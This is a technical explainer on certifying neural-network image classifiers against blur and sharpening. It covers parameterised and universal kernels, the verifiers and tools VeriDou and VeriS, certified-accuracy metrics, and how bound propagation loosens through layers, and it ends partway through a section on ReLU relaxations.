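# Neural network architectures with certified robustness to blur and other convolutional perturbations

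## The question and the ideas it needs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture, scores each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. A classifier that does well on clean pictures can fail on slightly blurred or sharpened copies. Blurring and sharpening both replace each pixel with a weighted mix of the pixels around it. This operation is called convolution, and a change of this kind is a *convolutional perturbation* (some papers write "convolutional attack" or "filtering attack"). For some networks, a program called a verifier can prove that no perturbation in a stated family changes the prediction. How often the proof succeeds depends on the network's training and its architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect. The question is whether one can choose an architecture that makes the proofs succeed more often. Mziou-Sallami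 and Adjed raised this possibility in 2022 in *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*.

Vibration blurs pictures taken by cameras on moving vehicles, as Duong, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*. If such a camera shakes diagonally while its shutter is open, every point of a truck in the picture smears along a short diagonal line. An engineer whose classifier labels the sharp picture correctly can test whether the label survives by blurring ten copies at different strengths and running the network on each. Ten correct answers are some reassurance, but blur strength varies continuously, and any of the infinitely many untested strengths in between might change the label from "truck" to "ship".

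A proof covers all of these values at once. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) attempted such proofs for ResNet18 (11.7 million parameters) on 50 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The perturbation was a diagonal blur, three pixels long, that ranged from no blur to full blur. The verifier proved that the label holds over the whole range for 40 images, and found a blur that changes the label for the other 10. Industrial users have begun to want such proofs too. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes the verification of a wildfire detector against its manufacturer's blur model.

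Exhaustive testing can prove that a network is robust on a given picture if the picture has only finitely many blurred versions. This is the case when the blur averages each pixel over a square whose side must be a whole number of pixels. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) uses this approach for 32 × 32 images, where the squares range from 2 × 2 to 32 × 32 and 31 runs of the network cover every case. Exhaustive testing is impossible when the blur's strength can take any value in an interval, and choosing the tests more cleverly does not give a proof either. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of robust networks, notes that known attacks can measure but not guarantee the robustness produced by adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately harmful inputs.

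### Convolution with a small kernel

A kernel is a small grid of numbers. To convolve an image *I* with a kernel *K*, one places the grid over each pixel in turn, multiplies each kernel entry by the pixel beneath it, and adds the products:

$$(I * K)[i,j] = \sum_{k,l} I[i+k,\, j+l]\; K[k,l]$$

For a 3 × 3 kernel, *k* and *l* each run over −1, 0 and 1. Signal-processing textbooks usually flip the kernel first, but machine-learning software usually does not. Flipping does not affect the result for the four kernels below, since rotating each by 180° leaves it unchanged.

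Suppose a 3×3 patch of pixels has brightness values 10, 20, 90 in the top row, 20, 60, 80 in the middle row, and 60, 20, 0 in the bottom row. The table gives the four basic kernels that Brückner and Lomuscio use and the value that each one puts in place of the central 60.

| Kernel | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | New centre value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 60 |
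| Box blur | all 1/9 | all 1/9 | all 1/9 | 40 |
| Sharpen | 0, −1/4, 0 | −1/4, 2, −1/4 | 0, −1/4, 0 | 85 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 0, 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0, 0 | 70 |

The identity kernel leaves the image unchanged. Box blur averages the nine pixels, 360/9 = 40. The motion-blur kernel averages only the three pixels on the rising diagonal, (90 + 60 + 60)/3 = 70, which is roughly what a sensor records when the camera moves along that diagonal. Sharpening doubles the centre pixel and subtracts the average of its four direct neighbours, 120 − 35 = 85, which exaggerates existing contrast. The entries of each kernel add up to 1, which preserves the image's overall brightness. A colour image has three channels, and the same kernel acts on each separately.

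The entries of a *parameterised kernel* change from those of the identity kernel to those of one of the other kernels as a variable *z* goes from 0 to 1. At *z* = 0 the kernel has no effect, and at *z* = 1 it has its full effect. In the motion-blur example, the centre value moves from 60 through 65 to 70 as *z* increases. The *strength* is the largest value that *z* may take.

Most verification research has dealt with a different disturbance, in which each pixel may move up or down by a small amount ε independently of the others. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) points out that this leaves out filtering, which changes an image's pixels in a coordinated way. Independent noise can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 colour image separately, whereas a parameterised motion blur moves them all along one straight line as *z* grows.

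### Certificates and the verdicts of a verifier

A *certificate* is a proof about one image and one stated set of perturbations. Write *f* for the network and 𝒦 for the family of kernels. The certificate establishes that

$$\text{for every } K \in \mathcal{K}: \quad \operatorname{argmax} f(I*K) = \operatorname{argmax} f(I),$$

or in words, that the highest score belongs to the same class for every kernel in the family. A verifier usually works with the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. If the margin stays above zero for every rival and every kernel, the certificate follows.

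A robustness proof holds only for the stated set of perturbations. Duong and colleagues took networks with certified rates of up to 100% under narrower specifications and verified them against a wider set that combines freely varying kernels with independent pixel noise. They found counterexamples in as many as 99% of cases. The earlier proofs were still correct, but they had never covered the wider set.

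Verifiers return one of three verdicts. *Safe* means that the proof succeeded. *Unsafe* means that the verifier found a counterexample, a concrete perturbation in the set that makes the network give the wrong label. *Undecided* means that it did neither. A *complete* verifier will return *safe* or *unsafe* if it has enough time, typically because it encodes the network as an exact system of constraints. An *incomplete* verifier replaces the network's exact behaviour with a simpler outer estimate, which is faster but may be too crude to give a definite verdict. In practice, a complete verifier can also return *undecided* because it runs under a time limit.

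An undecided case is therefore not evidence of failure. The rules of the annual competition for verification tools reflect this. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce an input that shows it. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the software that runs the network rounds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this rounding can move cases extremely close to a boundary to the other side.

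Most fast verifiers use *bound propagation*, which computes, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value the neurons can take on the perturbed inputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes the general idea as executing the network on an infinite set of inputs instead of a single one. The ranges can be wider than necessary, and usually are, but leaving out a possible value would invalidate the proof.

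*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. This takes little computation but discards information about how neurons vary together. For example, suppose a blur of strength *z*, with *z* between 0 and 1, gives two neurons the values 1 + 2*z* and 2*z*, and the margin is the first minus the second. The margin is always 1, so the image is safe. IBP bounds the first neuron between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, which only bounds the margin between −1 and 3. Since that range includes negative numbers, IBP can't determine whether the image is safe.

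*Linear relaxation* avoids this loss by keeping formulas instead of numbers. When it subtracts 2*z* from 1 + 2*z*, the *z* cancels and the margin is 1. It introduces error at the nonlinear parts of the network, especially the ReLU, a common unit that passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. If a ReLU's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, no single straight line describes the output, so the method encloses it between two lines. The upper line rises from 0 at input −1 to 1 at input 1, so it gives 1/2 at input 0, where the true output is 0. A ReLU whose input range includes both signs is *unstable*. The *tightness* of a method is how close its computed bounds are to the true range.

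Splitting the input range also helps. If we cut the range of *z* into four equal pieces and apply plain IBP to each, the lower bound on the margin is 0.5 in every piece, so IBP now proves the image safe. This *input splitting* is a form of branch and bound, a general strategy of dividing a problem when the bounds are too loose to settle it, then bounding each part. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

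### What belongs to the architecture

Albarghouthi treats a neural network as a graph of simple operations and calls the shape of that graph its architecture. The designer fixes it before training:

- the type of each layer, for instance *fully connected*, where each neuron receives every output of the layer before, or *convolutional*, where a small kernel scans the image for a pattern;
- the depth (number of layers) and the width (neurons or filters per layer);
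- the size of the kernels in each convolutional layer and their stride, which is the step by which they move across the image;
- the activation function, such as ReLU or the smooth sigmoid;
- any skip connections, which carry the input of a block of layers past the block and add it to the output.

The *weights* are the numbers that training sets. In a fully connected layer, they are the factors and offsets that the layer applies to its inputs. In a convolutional layer, they are the entries of its kernels. The word "kernel" has two meanings here. The kernels inside a convolutional network are part of the classifier and are learned in training, while the kernel of a convolutional perturbation represents the camera's shaking and acts on the picture before the classifier receives it.

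An architecture specifies a network's layers but not what the network learns in training. For example, CNN5, one of the networks in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), starts with a convolutional layer of 64 3 × 3 filters with stride 1. Two more convolutional layers follow, both with stride 2, the first with 64 filters and the second with 128. Then comes a fully connected layer of 512 neurons. Each of these layers also has batch normalisation (a rescaling step) and a ReLU.

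Architectures are hard to rank because a certificate applies to a trained network with particular weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same architecture end with different weights, and their certified robustness can differ widely. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) is about this variation. The claim that architecture A is easier to certify than architecture B is therefore about what tends to happen when both are trained in a given way, and comparing one trained copy of each is weak evidence for it.

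### Certified accuracy and certified fraction

Papers report certification results in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a network classifies 90% of the unperturbed test images correctly (its *clean accuracy*) and a verifier finds certificates for 60% of those correctly classified images (the *certified fraction*). The *certified accuracy* is the share of all test images that are both correctly classified and certified, which is 0.90 × 0.60 = 54%.

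The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. A second network with 70% clean accuracy and a certified fraction of 75% beats the first by 15 points on certified fraction, but its certified accuracy is lower, at 52.5%. In the extreme case, a network labels every picture "truck". No blur can change its output, so its certified fraction is 100%, but on ten equally common classes its certified accuracy is 10%. A procedure that chose architectures by certified fraction alone would give this network the highest possible score.

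Mziou-Sallami and Adjed divide the number of verified images by the number of correctly classified ones, so their scores are certified fractions. Brückner and Lomuscio incorrectly quote the best of those scores, 30%, as "verified accuracy". Their own result for ResNet18, 40 out of 50, is also a certified fraction (80%), because they selected only images that the network classified correctly. Converting either figure into a certified accuracy requires the clean accuracy of the same network.

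### Where the question comes from

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed present a way to certify a classifier against every blur-like kernel of a given size. They believed it was the first proof method for images altered by an arbitrary kernel. The claim has to be limited to arbitrary kernels because *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* had already handled averaging filters by enumeration five years earlier. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tested nine pre-trained networks, some fully connected and some convolutional, and the two kinds scored differently.

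In the conclusion of their paper, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed name two directions for later work. The first is to make the bounds more precise. Brückner and Lomuscio have since obtained much tighter bounds on existing network designs by certifying one specific type of blur at a time. The second, given in the last sentence, is to consider "the optimisation of neural network architecture" in order to train networks that are provably robust to convolutional attacks. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed propose no method for this. In that sentence, they do not specify which architectures to choose from or what score to use, and they do not separate the effect of architecture from that of training, although either could make a network easy to certify.

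## Turning a family of kernels into a set of inputs

Most verifiers require a lower and an upper bound on each number that enters the network. A family of kernels such as "all diagonal blurs up to strength 0.4" has to be converted to this form. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed bound the pixels. Brückner and Lomuscio bound the variable that controls the kernel and add a layer that computes the pixels from it. The choice affects both what a certificate covers and how often a verifier can find one.

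### Limits on every pixel

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed wanted to avoid committing to a particular filter. Fog and snow disturb a picture differently from place to place, and they saw no practical way to write down a separate kernel for each pixel. They bound each pixel instead. For a kernel of size *k* × *k*, the method looks at the *k* × *k* square centred on a pixel, its neighbourhood *N*, and takes the smallest and largest values there:

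$$l[i,j] = \min_{(p,q)\in N(i,j)} I[p,q], \qquad u[i,j] = \max_{(p,q)\in N(i,j)} I[p,q]$$

At the border of the picture, the method ignores the part of the square that falls outside. Each pixel may then take any value between its two bounds, independently of the other pixels. These bounds have the same form as bounds for independent noise, so any verifier that handles noise can use them. Unlike the noise bounds, their width depends on the picture, so they are very narrow in a patch of clear sky and wide next to a sharp edge.

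The bounds hold for every kernel whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. Such a kernel replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and a weighted average cannot be smaller than the smallest value or larger than the largest:

$$l = l\sum K \;\le\; \sum I\,K \;\le\; u\sum K = u$$

The method requires a kernel's entries to lie in [0, 1] and sum to one, as Duong and colleagues state. Brückner and Lomuscio describe it as covering every kernel with entries between 0 and 1, which is too broad. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with nine entries of 1 turns a uniform grey of 0.1 into 0.9, although the bounds allow only 0.1. The method does not cover sharpening kernels, because they have negative entries.

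The bounds can also fail at the border, because software often pads a picture with zeros before convolving it so that the output keeps its size. On an all-white picture, every neighbourhood bound is 1, but at a corner a zero-padded 3 × 3 box blur averages four white pixels with five zeros and gives 4/9. A certificate from this method therefore covers blurs that average only real pixels at the border, but not necessarily zero-padded ones.

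### Why the box contains pictures that no blur produces

Suppose five neighbouring pixels in a row have brightness (0, 0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3), where 0 is black and 1 is white. For a kernel with three entries, the neighbourhood method gives the middle three pixels the ranges [0, 0.9], [0, 0.9] and [0.3, 0.9].

Some kernel reaches each of these limits. For example, the kernel (1, 0, 0) brings the centre pixel down to 0 by copying the left neighbour into every pixel. More generally, a kernel with a single 1 away from its centre shifts the whole picture. A certificate for 3 × 3 kernels therefore also covers shifts of one pixel in any direction, except at the border, and one for 9 × 9 kernels covers shifts of up to four pixels. This is a demanding requirement for a classifier if the engineer only wants to know about slight blur.

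Different pixels reach their limits under different kernels, so the box of allowed values includes pictures that no single kernel produces, such as (0.9, 0, 0.9). The left pixel can only reach 0.9 if the kernel puts all its weight on the right-hand neighbour, but that kernel gives the centre pixel the value 0.3, not 0.

The mismatch between the box and the set of pictures it encloses grows with the size of the picture. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine entries that must add up to 1, so only eight are free. Applying such kernels to a given picture therefore produces a set with at most eight dimensions, while the box around that set can have 3,072 for a 32 × 32 colour picture.

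The box contains exactly the pictures that could arise if each pixel, in each colour channel, had its own kernel, because every value in a pixel's range is some weighted average of its neighbourhood. This is close to the fog that motivated the method. Real blur can also vary across a picture, for example when a camera rotates and smears the corners more than the centre. But it usually varies smoothly, while the box lets adjacent pixels have unrelated kernels.

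A *safe* verdict on the box still proves robustness to every blur the method covers. An *unsafe* verdict does not prove that a blur can fool the network, because the counterexample *x*′ may not be a blurred copy of the original image *I*. One can check by trying to solve *I* ∗ *K* = *x*′ for the entries of *K*. If no admissible kernel solves the equations, robustness to blur remains undecided.

### One variable for the strength

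Brückner and Lomuscio start from kernels whose entries are affine functions of some variables, that is, constants plus multiples of the variables:

$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{m} A_i z_i + B$$

The *A*<sub>i</sub> and *B* are fixed grids of numbers with the same shape as the kernel. Convolution is linear in the kernel: scaling the kernel scales the result, and adding two kernels adds their results. Therefore

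$$I * K = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (I * A_i)\, z_i + I * B$$

The picture *I* is known, so each *I* ∗ *A*<sub>i</sub> is a grid of known numbers. Ordinary software can compute the *m* + 1 convolutions once, without knowing the values of the variables.

For a single type of blur, the strength variable *z* is enough. Since the kernel is the identity at *z* = 0 and the full blur *P* at *z* = 1, *B* is the identity kernel and *A* is *P* minus the identity. For the diagonal motion blur of size 3, this gives

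$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac13 \\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The same construction works for other kernels and sizes. In a motion blur of length *s*, the centre entry falls from 1 to 1/*s* while the other entries on the line rise from 0 to 1/*s*. In a box blur, all entries end at 1/*s*². In a sharpening kernel, the centre rises from 1 to 2, and the surrounding entries in a diamond (4 of them at size 3, 12 at size 5) fall from 0 to equal values that sum to −1. The entries of the identity and *P* each sum to 1, so the entries of *A* sum to 0 and the kernel preserves brightness at every strength in between.

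The recipe needs a kernel with a centre, so the kernel's size must be odd. For even sizes, Brückner and Lomuscio derive a substitute that spreads the 1 over the four middle entries, but this is a 2 × 2 box blur, so *z* = 0 no longer returns the original picture. They leave even sizes out of their experiments.

The last step is to write the two results as columns of numbers, *r*<sub>A</sub> = *I* ∗ *A* and *r*<sub>B</sub> = *I* ∗ *B*, and to place a linear layer in front of the network that computes

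$$x(z) = r_A\, z + r_B$$

The enlarged network has a single input, *z*, which ranges from 0 to the chosen strength. The new layer's weights encode the picture, so each picture needs its own version of that layer. The rest of the network stays the same, and a standard verifier can process the enlarged network.

In the three-pixel example, a blur that averages three pixels in a row would turn (0, 0.9, 0.3) into (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) at full strength. Subtracting the original row from the blurred row gives *r*<sub>A</sub> = (0.3, −0.5, 0.2), and *r*<sub>B</sub> is the original row. The table compares the resulting ranges at strength 0.4 with those of the neighbourhood method.

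| Pixel | Value as *z* grows | Range at strength 0.4 | Neighbourhood range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.3*z* | [0, 0.12] | [0, 0.9] |
| Centre | 0.9 − 0.5*z* | [0.7, 0.9] | [0, 0.9] |
| Right | 0.3 + 0.2*z* | [0.3, 0.38] | [0.3, 0.9] |

Part of the gap arises because the neighbourhood method has a setting for kernel size but not for strength. We could add one by allowing any averaging kernel but mixing at most 40% of its result into the original picture. The centre pixel's range would then be [0.54, 0.9], still almost twice as wide as [0.7, 0.9], because the method would still allow any averaging kernel.

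The ranges in the table also understate the difference, since the three pixels now move together. If the centre pixel is at 0.8, then *z* is 0.2, the left pixel must be 0.06 and the right one 0.34. The set of inputs is a line segment from (0, 0.9, 0.3) to (0.12, 0.7, 0.38). It contains exactly the pictures in the family, so any counterexample on it is a blurred picture that an engineer can inspect. Plain IBP would lose this advantage at the first layer and produce a box again, though a much smaller one. Linear relaxation or input splitting can preserve much of the advantage.

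The same scheme covers sharpening, because the derivation does not require kernel entries to be positive. But sharpening can push pixels outside the normal brightness range. The one-dimensional sharpening kernel (−1/2, 2, −1/2) raises the centre pixel of the example from 0.9 to 1.65. A camera or an image file would clip this value to 1, but the linear layer does not, so the proof applies to the unclipped values.

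### What a single variable leaves out

A certificate on the line segment is exact for a narrower family than the name "motion blur" suggests. At half strength, a five-pixel motion blur has the weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), which produce a sharp picture with a faint smear over it. A camera that shook for a shorter time would produce a shorter smear, with a kernel such as (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). No value of *z* gives this kernel, because the outer entries are zero only when *z* = 0, where there is no blur. A certificate for five-pixel blur at every strength therefore does not cover three-pixel blur, which needs a separate proof.

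The angle is fixed too. Separate proofs for 0°, 15°, 30° and so on don't cover a camera shake at 20°. Giving each angle its own variable and allowing mixtures doesn't help, because a mixture of a horizontal and a diagonal blur smears each point into two crossing lines. At size 5, a line at an angle in between passes through positions that neither of them touches.

Applying two blurs in succession causes a different problem, because the combined kernel is not affine in their strengths. If a motion blur of strength *z*₁ precedes a box blur of strength *z*₂, the combined kernel contains the product *z*₁*z*₂. Replacing the product with a third variable that ranges freely between 0 and 1 would make the layer linear again, but the input set would then contain combinations that no pair of strengths produces.

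Sensor noise is not a convolution, and pictures taken in poor light from a moving vehicle are likely to have both noise and blur.

### Freeing the kernel entries and adding noise

Duong and colleagues address the missing angles and the missing noise with a tool called VeriDou. It gives each entry of the kernel its own variable:

$$K(Z) = \mathrm{Id} + \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\, U_{ij}, \qquad l_{ij} \le z_{ij} \le u_{ij}$$

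Id is the identity kernel, and *U*<sub>ij</sub> has a 1 at position (*i*, *j*) and zeros elsewhere. Convolving a picture with *U*<sub>ij</sub> only shifts it, so the perturbed picture is the original plus a weighted sum of shifted copies, with weights that vary independently. The paper calls this a *universal* convolutional perturbation, and uses *restricted* for families that interpolate between the identity and fixed target kernels. To cover five-pixel motion blur at every angle from 0° to 45°, it varies only the entries that the blur line passes over as it turns. In its example, 11 of the 25 entries range from 0 to 1/5, and the other 14 stay at zero.

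A *dual* perturbation combines such a blur with independent noise on the pixels. The input to the original network becomes

$$X + \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,(X * U_{ij}) + R \times C$$

where *R* holds a separate noise value for each pixel, between −ε and ε, and *C* is a mask of zeros and ones that selects the pixels to disturb. The expression is linear in all the variables, so a single layer in front of the network can still compute it. For a 5 × 5 kernel and a 32 × 32 colour picture, that layer has up to 25 + 3,072 = 3,097 inputs instead of one.

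The noise enters after the blur, as in a real sensor, where the light is already blurred when the electronics add noise. If the noise came first, the kernel would blur it too. The formula would then contain products of noise and kernel variables, which a linear layer could not represent exactly.

The definition of a universal perturbation does not require the kernel entries to add up to 1. In the example with 11 free entries, their sum can be anything from 0 to 2.2. At one extreme the picture turns black, and at the other its brightness more than doubles, so the set includes pictures that are darkened or brightened rather than blurred. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* warns that kernels with several independent variables may break constraints such as a sum of 1, and may lead to spurious counterexamples. The constraint would not be hard to add. Setting the centre entry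 to 1 minus the sum of the other entries keeps the layer linear and removes one variable.

Duong and colleagues also prove that universal kernels include all restricted ones. They derive the values of *z*<sub>ij</sub> that reproduce a given restricted kernel, but do not check that these values fall within the limits *l*<sub>ij</sub> and *u*<sub>ij</sub>. For example, a full three-pixel motion blur lowers the centre entry by 2/3, so the inclusion holds only if the limits allow a decrease that large.

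The experiments used networks for five benchmarks, including fully connected, convolutional and residual networks (which have skip connections), with 270,000 to 3.8 million parameters. The 14,340 verification problems had kernels of size 5, 7 and 9, noise of up to ±0.04 and a limit of 30 seconds each. The verifiers were α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Venus. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on the 300 problems with motion blur at 0°.

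| Input set | Certified | Counterexample | Undecided | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 169 | 73 | 58 | 56.3% |
| Universal | 135 | 120 | 45 | 45.0% |
| Dual, noise on half of the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 | 25.0% |
| Dual, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 | 16.7% |

The problems use only correctly classified pictures, so the last column gives certified fractions, although Duong and colleagues call them "robustness accuracy". They also measure angles differently from Brückner and Lomuscio, which matters when comparing the two papers' numbers. The 0° kernel is a horizontal line in Duong and colleagues' paper and a vertical line in Brückner and Lomuscio's.

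In this table, freeing the kernel entries reduces the number of certificates by 34, and adding noise to all pixels reduces it by another 85. Noise alone does little harm to these networks. Without blur, it led to counterexamples in at most 20% of the problems for any benchmark, and in none for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). So the damage comes from combining the two, because a picture that blur has already moved towards a decision boundary needs only a little noise to cross it.

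A second experiment suggests that changes to the kernel produce more of the counterexamples than noise does. With noise of ±0.01 and no blur, the verifier found no counterexamples for CIFAR-100. When the kernel entries could also move by 0.1, the share of problems with counterexamples rose to 85%, and increasing the noise to ±0.04 raised it only to 88%. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the three figures were 5%, 21% and 33%. Part of the increase for CIFAR-100 may come from brighter images, since raising all 25 entries of a 5 × 5 kernel by 0.1 takes their sum from 1 to 3.5. But the counterexamples the verifiers returned score around 0.8 on a structural similarity measure where 1 means identical. Scores that high would be surprising if most of the images were heavily overexposed.

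The results for unknown angles have the same ambiguity. For motion blur between 0° and 30°, α,β-CROWN certified 189 of 270 problems when the restricted family contained only a few fixed angles in that range, and 98 of 270 when the universal family covered the whole range. Some certificates must have been lost because of real blurs at intermediate angles, and others may have been lost because of kernels that are not blurs at any angle, but the counts don't show how many were lost for each reason. Fixing the kernel's sum at 1 would at least remove the brightness changes.

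More variables also make verification harder. Duong and colleagues tested kernels with no particular meaning and varied the share of entries that were free to change. In one group of 300 problems, α,β-CROWN left 87 undecided when 20% of the entries were free and 168 when all of them were, while the number of counterexamples it found fell from 81 to 58. Freeing more entries should not make a network safer, so the verifier probably ran out of time before finding the missing counterexamples.

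### Perturbations that need a small network of their own

VeriS, the tool in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, extends the idea of an added layer to changes that no single linear layer can express. For blur and other filters that act identically everywhere, it uses the formula

$$x(z) = z\,(P * x - x) + x$$

On the right-hand side, *x* is the original picture or sound and *P* is the full filter. This is the same line segment that Brückner and Lomuscio use, since convolving *x* with *P* minus the identity gives *P* ∗ *x* − *x*. The new part concerns changes that vary with position. The paper's example is time-warping, which speeds up some parts of a recording and slows down others.

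In a warped signal, position *i* takes its value from position *i* + *z* · *c*<sub>i</sub>, where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the full offset for that position. This usually falls between two samples, so VeriS interpolates. The weight of sample *j* in the new value at position *i* is

$$P[i,j] = \psi(i + z\,c_i - j), \qquad \psi(t) = \max(0,\, 1 - |t|)$$

Suppose the samples at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.9 and 0.3, and the offset at position 1 is 2. As *z* goes from 0 to 1, the new value at position 1 climbs from 0 to 0.9 at *z* = 0.5 and then drops to 0.3. A straight line can't do this, so the added part needs nonlinear units. VeriS builds them from ReLUs, using |*t*| = ReLU(*t*) + ReLU(−*t*) and hence

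$$\psi(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)\big)$$

This rewriting leaves the function unchanged but makes it much easier to verify, because the verifiers have good relaxations for ReLUs and poor ones for absolute values. The verifiers solved 947 of the 1,944 time-warping problems with both this rewriting and the merging of neighbouring linear steps into single layers, and none with neither.

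The formula makes the network much larger because it needs three ReLUs for every pair of positions. A speech recording of 4,000 samples has 16 million pairs, so the enlarged speech networks have about 48 million neurons, compared with 41,000 when the perturbation is a simple filter. The paper's time-warping experiments use only sound and heart recordings. The same construction could in principle describe image distortions that vary from place to place, but even a 32 × 32 picture, with 1,024 positions, would need about three million extra ReLUs.

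The abstract reports that VeriS "successfully verifies 78%" of the specifications. That figure (4,289 of 5,508 problems) includes every definite verdict, even when the verifier found a counterexample. Certificates account for 3,529 problems, or 64%. On the image networks, which were tested only on motion blur, NeuralSAT certified fewer problems as the blur got stronger: 523 of 540 at strength 0.1, 374 at 0.5 and 202 at full strength.

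These tests also show the advantage of having a single variable. On the motion-blur problems, α,β-CROWN resolved roughly 77% to 81% of cases when it split the range of *z*, and 65% to 70% when it split on individual neurons instead. Splitting *z* into ten pieces creates ten smaller problems, whereas splitting each of the 25 variables of a universal 5 × 5 kernel into ten would create 10²⁵, so a verifier must choose very carefully which variables to split, or split on neurons instead.

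### Generality against tightness

The four ways of describing the inputs differ mainly in how much they include beyond the intended blurs. The table assumes a 5 × 5 kernel and a 32 × 32 colour image.

| Input set | Variables | Blurs covered | Other pictures in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood ranges | 3,072 | every averaging kernel, away from zero-padded borders | pictures with an unrelated kernel at each pixel |
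| Parameterised kernel | 1 | one type, at one angle and length | none |
| Universal kernel | up to 25 | all types and angles within the limits | brightness changes and kernels with no physical meaning |
| Universal kernel plus noise | up to 3,097 | the same, with sensor noise | the same, with worst-case noise |

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* gives an idea of how much the extra pictures can matter by comparing VeriS with a version of the neighbourhood method that also allows negative kernel entries. On 3,564 problems with filters and blurs, the neighbourhood version certified nothing. It ran out of time on 18 and returned a counterexample for each of the rest. VeriS certified 2,582 of the same problems, so at least 2,564 of the neighbourhood version's counterexamples were false alarms that no filter in the intended family could have caused.

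The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original method. The extended version does not use the condition that the entries add up to 1, which can make its ranges wider. The paper concedes that tighter intervals may exist. But Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the original method and could not certify any images with it on their networks either.

Results of this kind are no use for ranking architectures, because when every candidate network scores zero, the scores can't separate them, even if some handle real blur much better than others. A parameterised kernel avoids this, because one can raise its strength until some networks keep their certificates and others lose them. However, the highest-scoring network may resist only that particular blur. The line segment for a 45° blur generally shares only the original image with the segment for a 135° blur, so a certificate for one implies nothing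 about the other.

Using many narrow families reduces that danger without going back to a box. Certifying a picture for every combination of twelve angles and three blur lengths takes 36 proofs, each with a single variable, and the picture counts as certified only if all of them succeed. These proofs don't cover the angles in between. Covering those would require a set with a few more variables that contains the kernels between two neighbouring angles but keeps each kernel's sum at 1.

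## How layers loosen or preserve the bounds

With a parameterised kernel, the verifier's input set contains only blurred images. Proofs can still fail because the computed ranges usually widen faster than the true ones as they pass through the network. Plain IBP loses precision in layers that sum many inputs, while linear relaxation loses it at the activation functions.

### One neuron under a blur

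Take a neuron in the first layer with weights *w* and offset *b*, and write *r* for the change in each pixel per unit of *z*. Before the ReLU, the neuron's value is

$$w\cdot x(z) + b = (w\cdot r)\,z + \text{constant}$$

As *z* goes from 0 to the strength *s*, this value covers a range of width *s*|*w*·*r*|. Plain IBP bounds each pixel separately and then takes the worst combination, which gives a width of *s* Σ|*w*<sub>i</sub>||*r*<sub>i</sub>|.

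Suppose a full blur darkens two neighbouring pixels by 0.5 and 0.4, so that *r* = (−0.5, −0.4). A neuron with weights (1, −1) computes the difference between the two pixels. At *s* = 1 this difference changes by only 0.1, but the IBP interval has width 0.9 because IBP allows one pixel to darken while the other stays unchanged.

The overestimate tends to grow with the number of inputs. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, the expected true width divided by the expected interval width is

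$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}{\sum_i |r_i|}$$

which equals 1/√*n* when all *n* inputs change by the same amount. A 3 × 3 filter over three colour channels has 27 inputs, so the intervals come out about 5 times too wide. For a fully connected neuron that receives all 3,072 numbers of a 32 × 32 colour picture, they come out about 55 times too wide.

This loss is easy to avoid in the first layer. The layer that encodes the blur and the first layer of the network are both linear, so a verifier can multiply them to get *w*·*r* before computing any bounds. This stops working at the first ReLU, because the layers on either side of it can't be combined into one linear layer.

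Linear relaxation doesn't need the trick, because it carries the formula −0.1*z* plus a constant through any convolutional or fully connected layer without error.

### Where an unstable ReLU breaks the cancellation

Suppose a ReLU has input *v* between *l* and *u*, with *l* below zero and *u* above it. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, write out the standard enclosure of its output *y*, which has the shape of a triangle:

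$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge v, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}$$

For a stable ReLU, the output is exactly *v* or exactly 0, so there is no loss. For an unstable one, the triangle is thickest at *v* = 0, where it allows any output from 0 to |*l*|*u*/(*u* − *l*). This thickness is at most a quarter of the input range, and much less when the range barely crosses zero.

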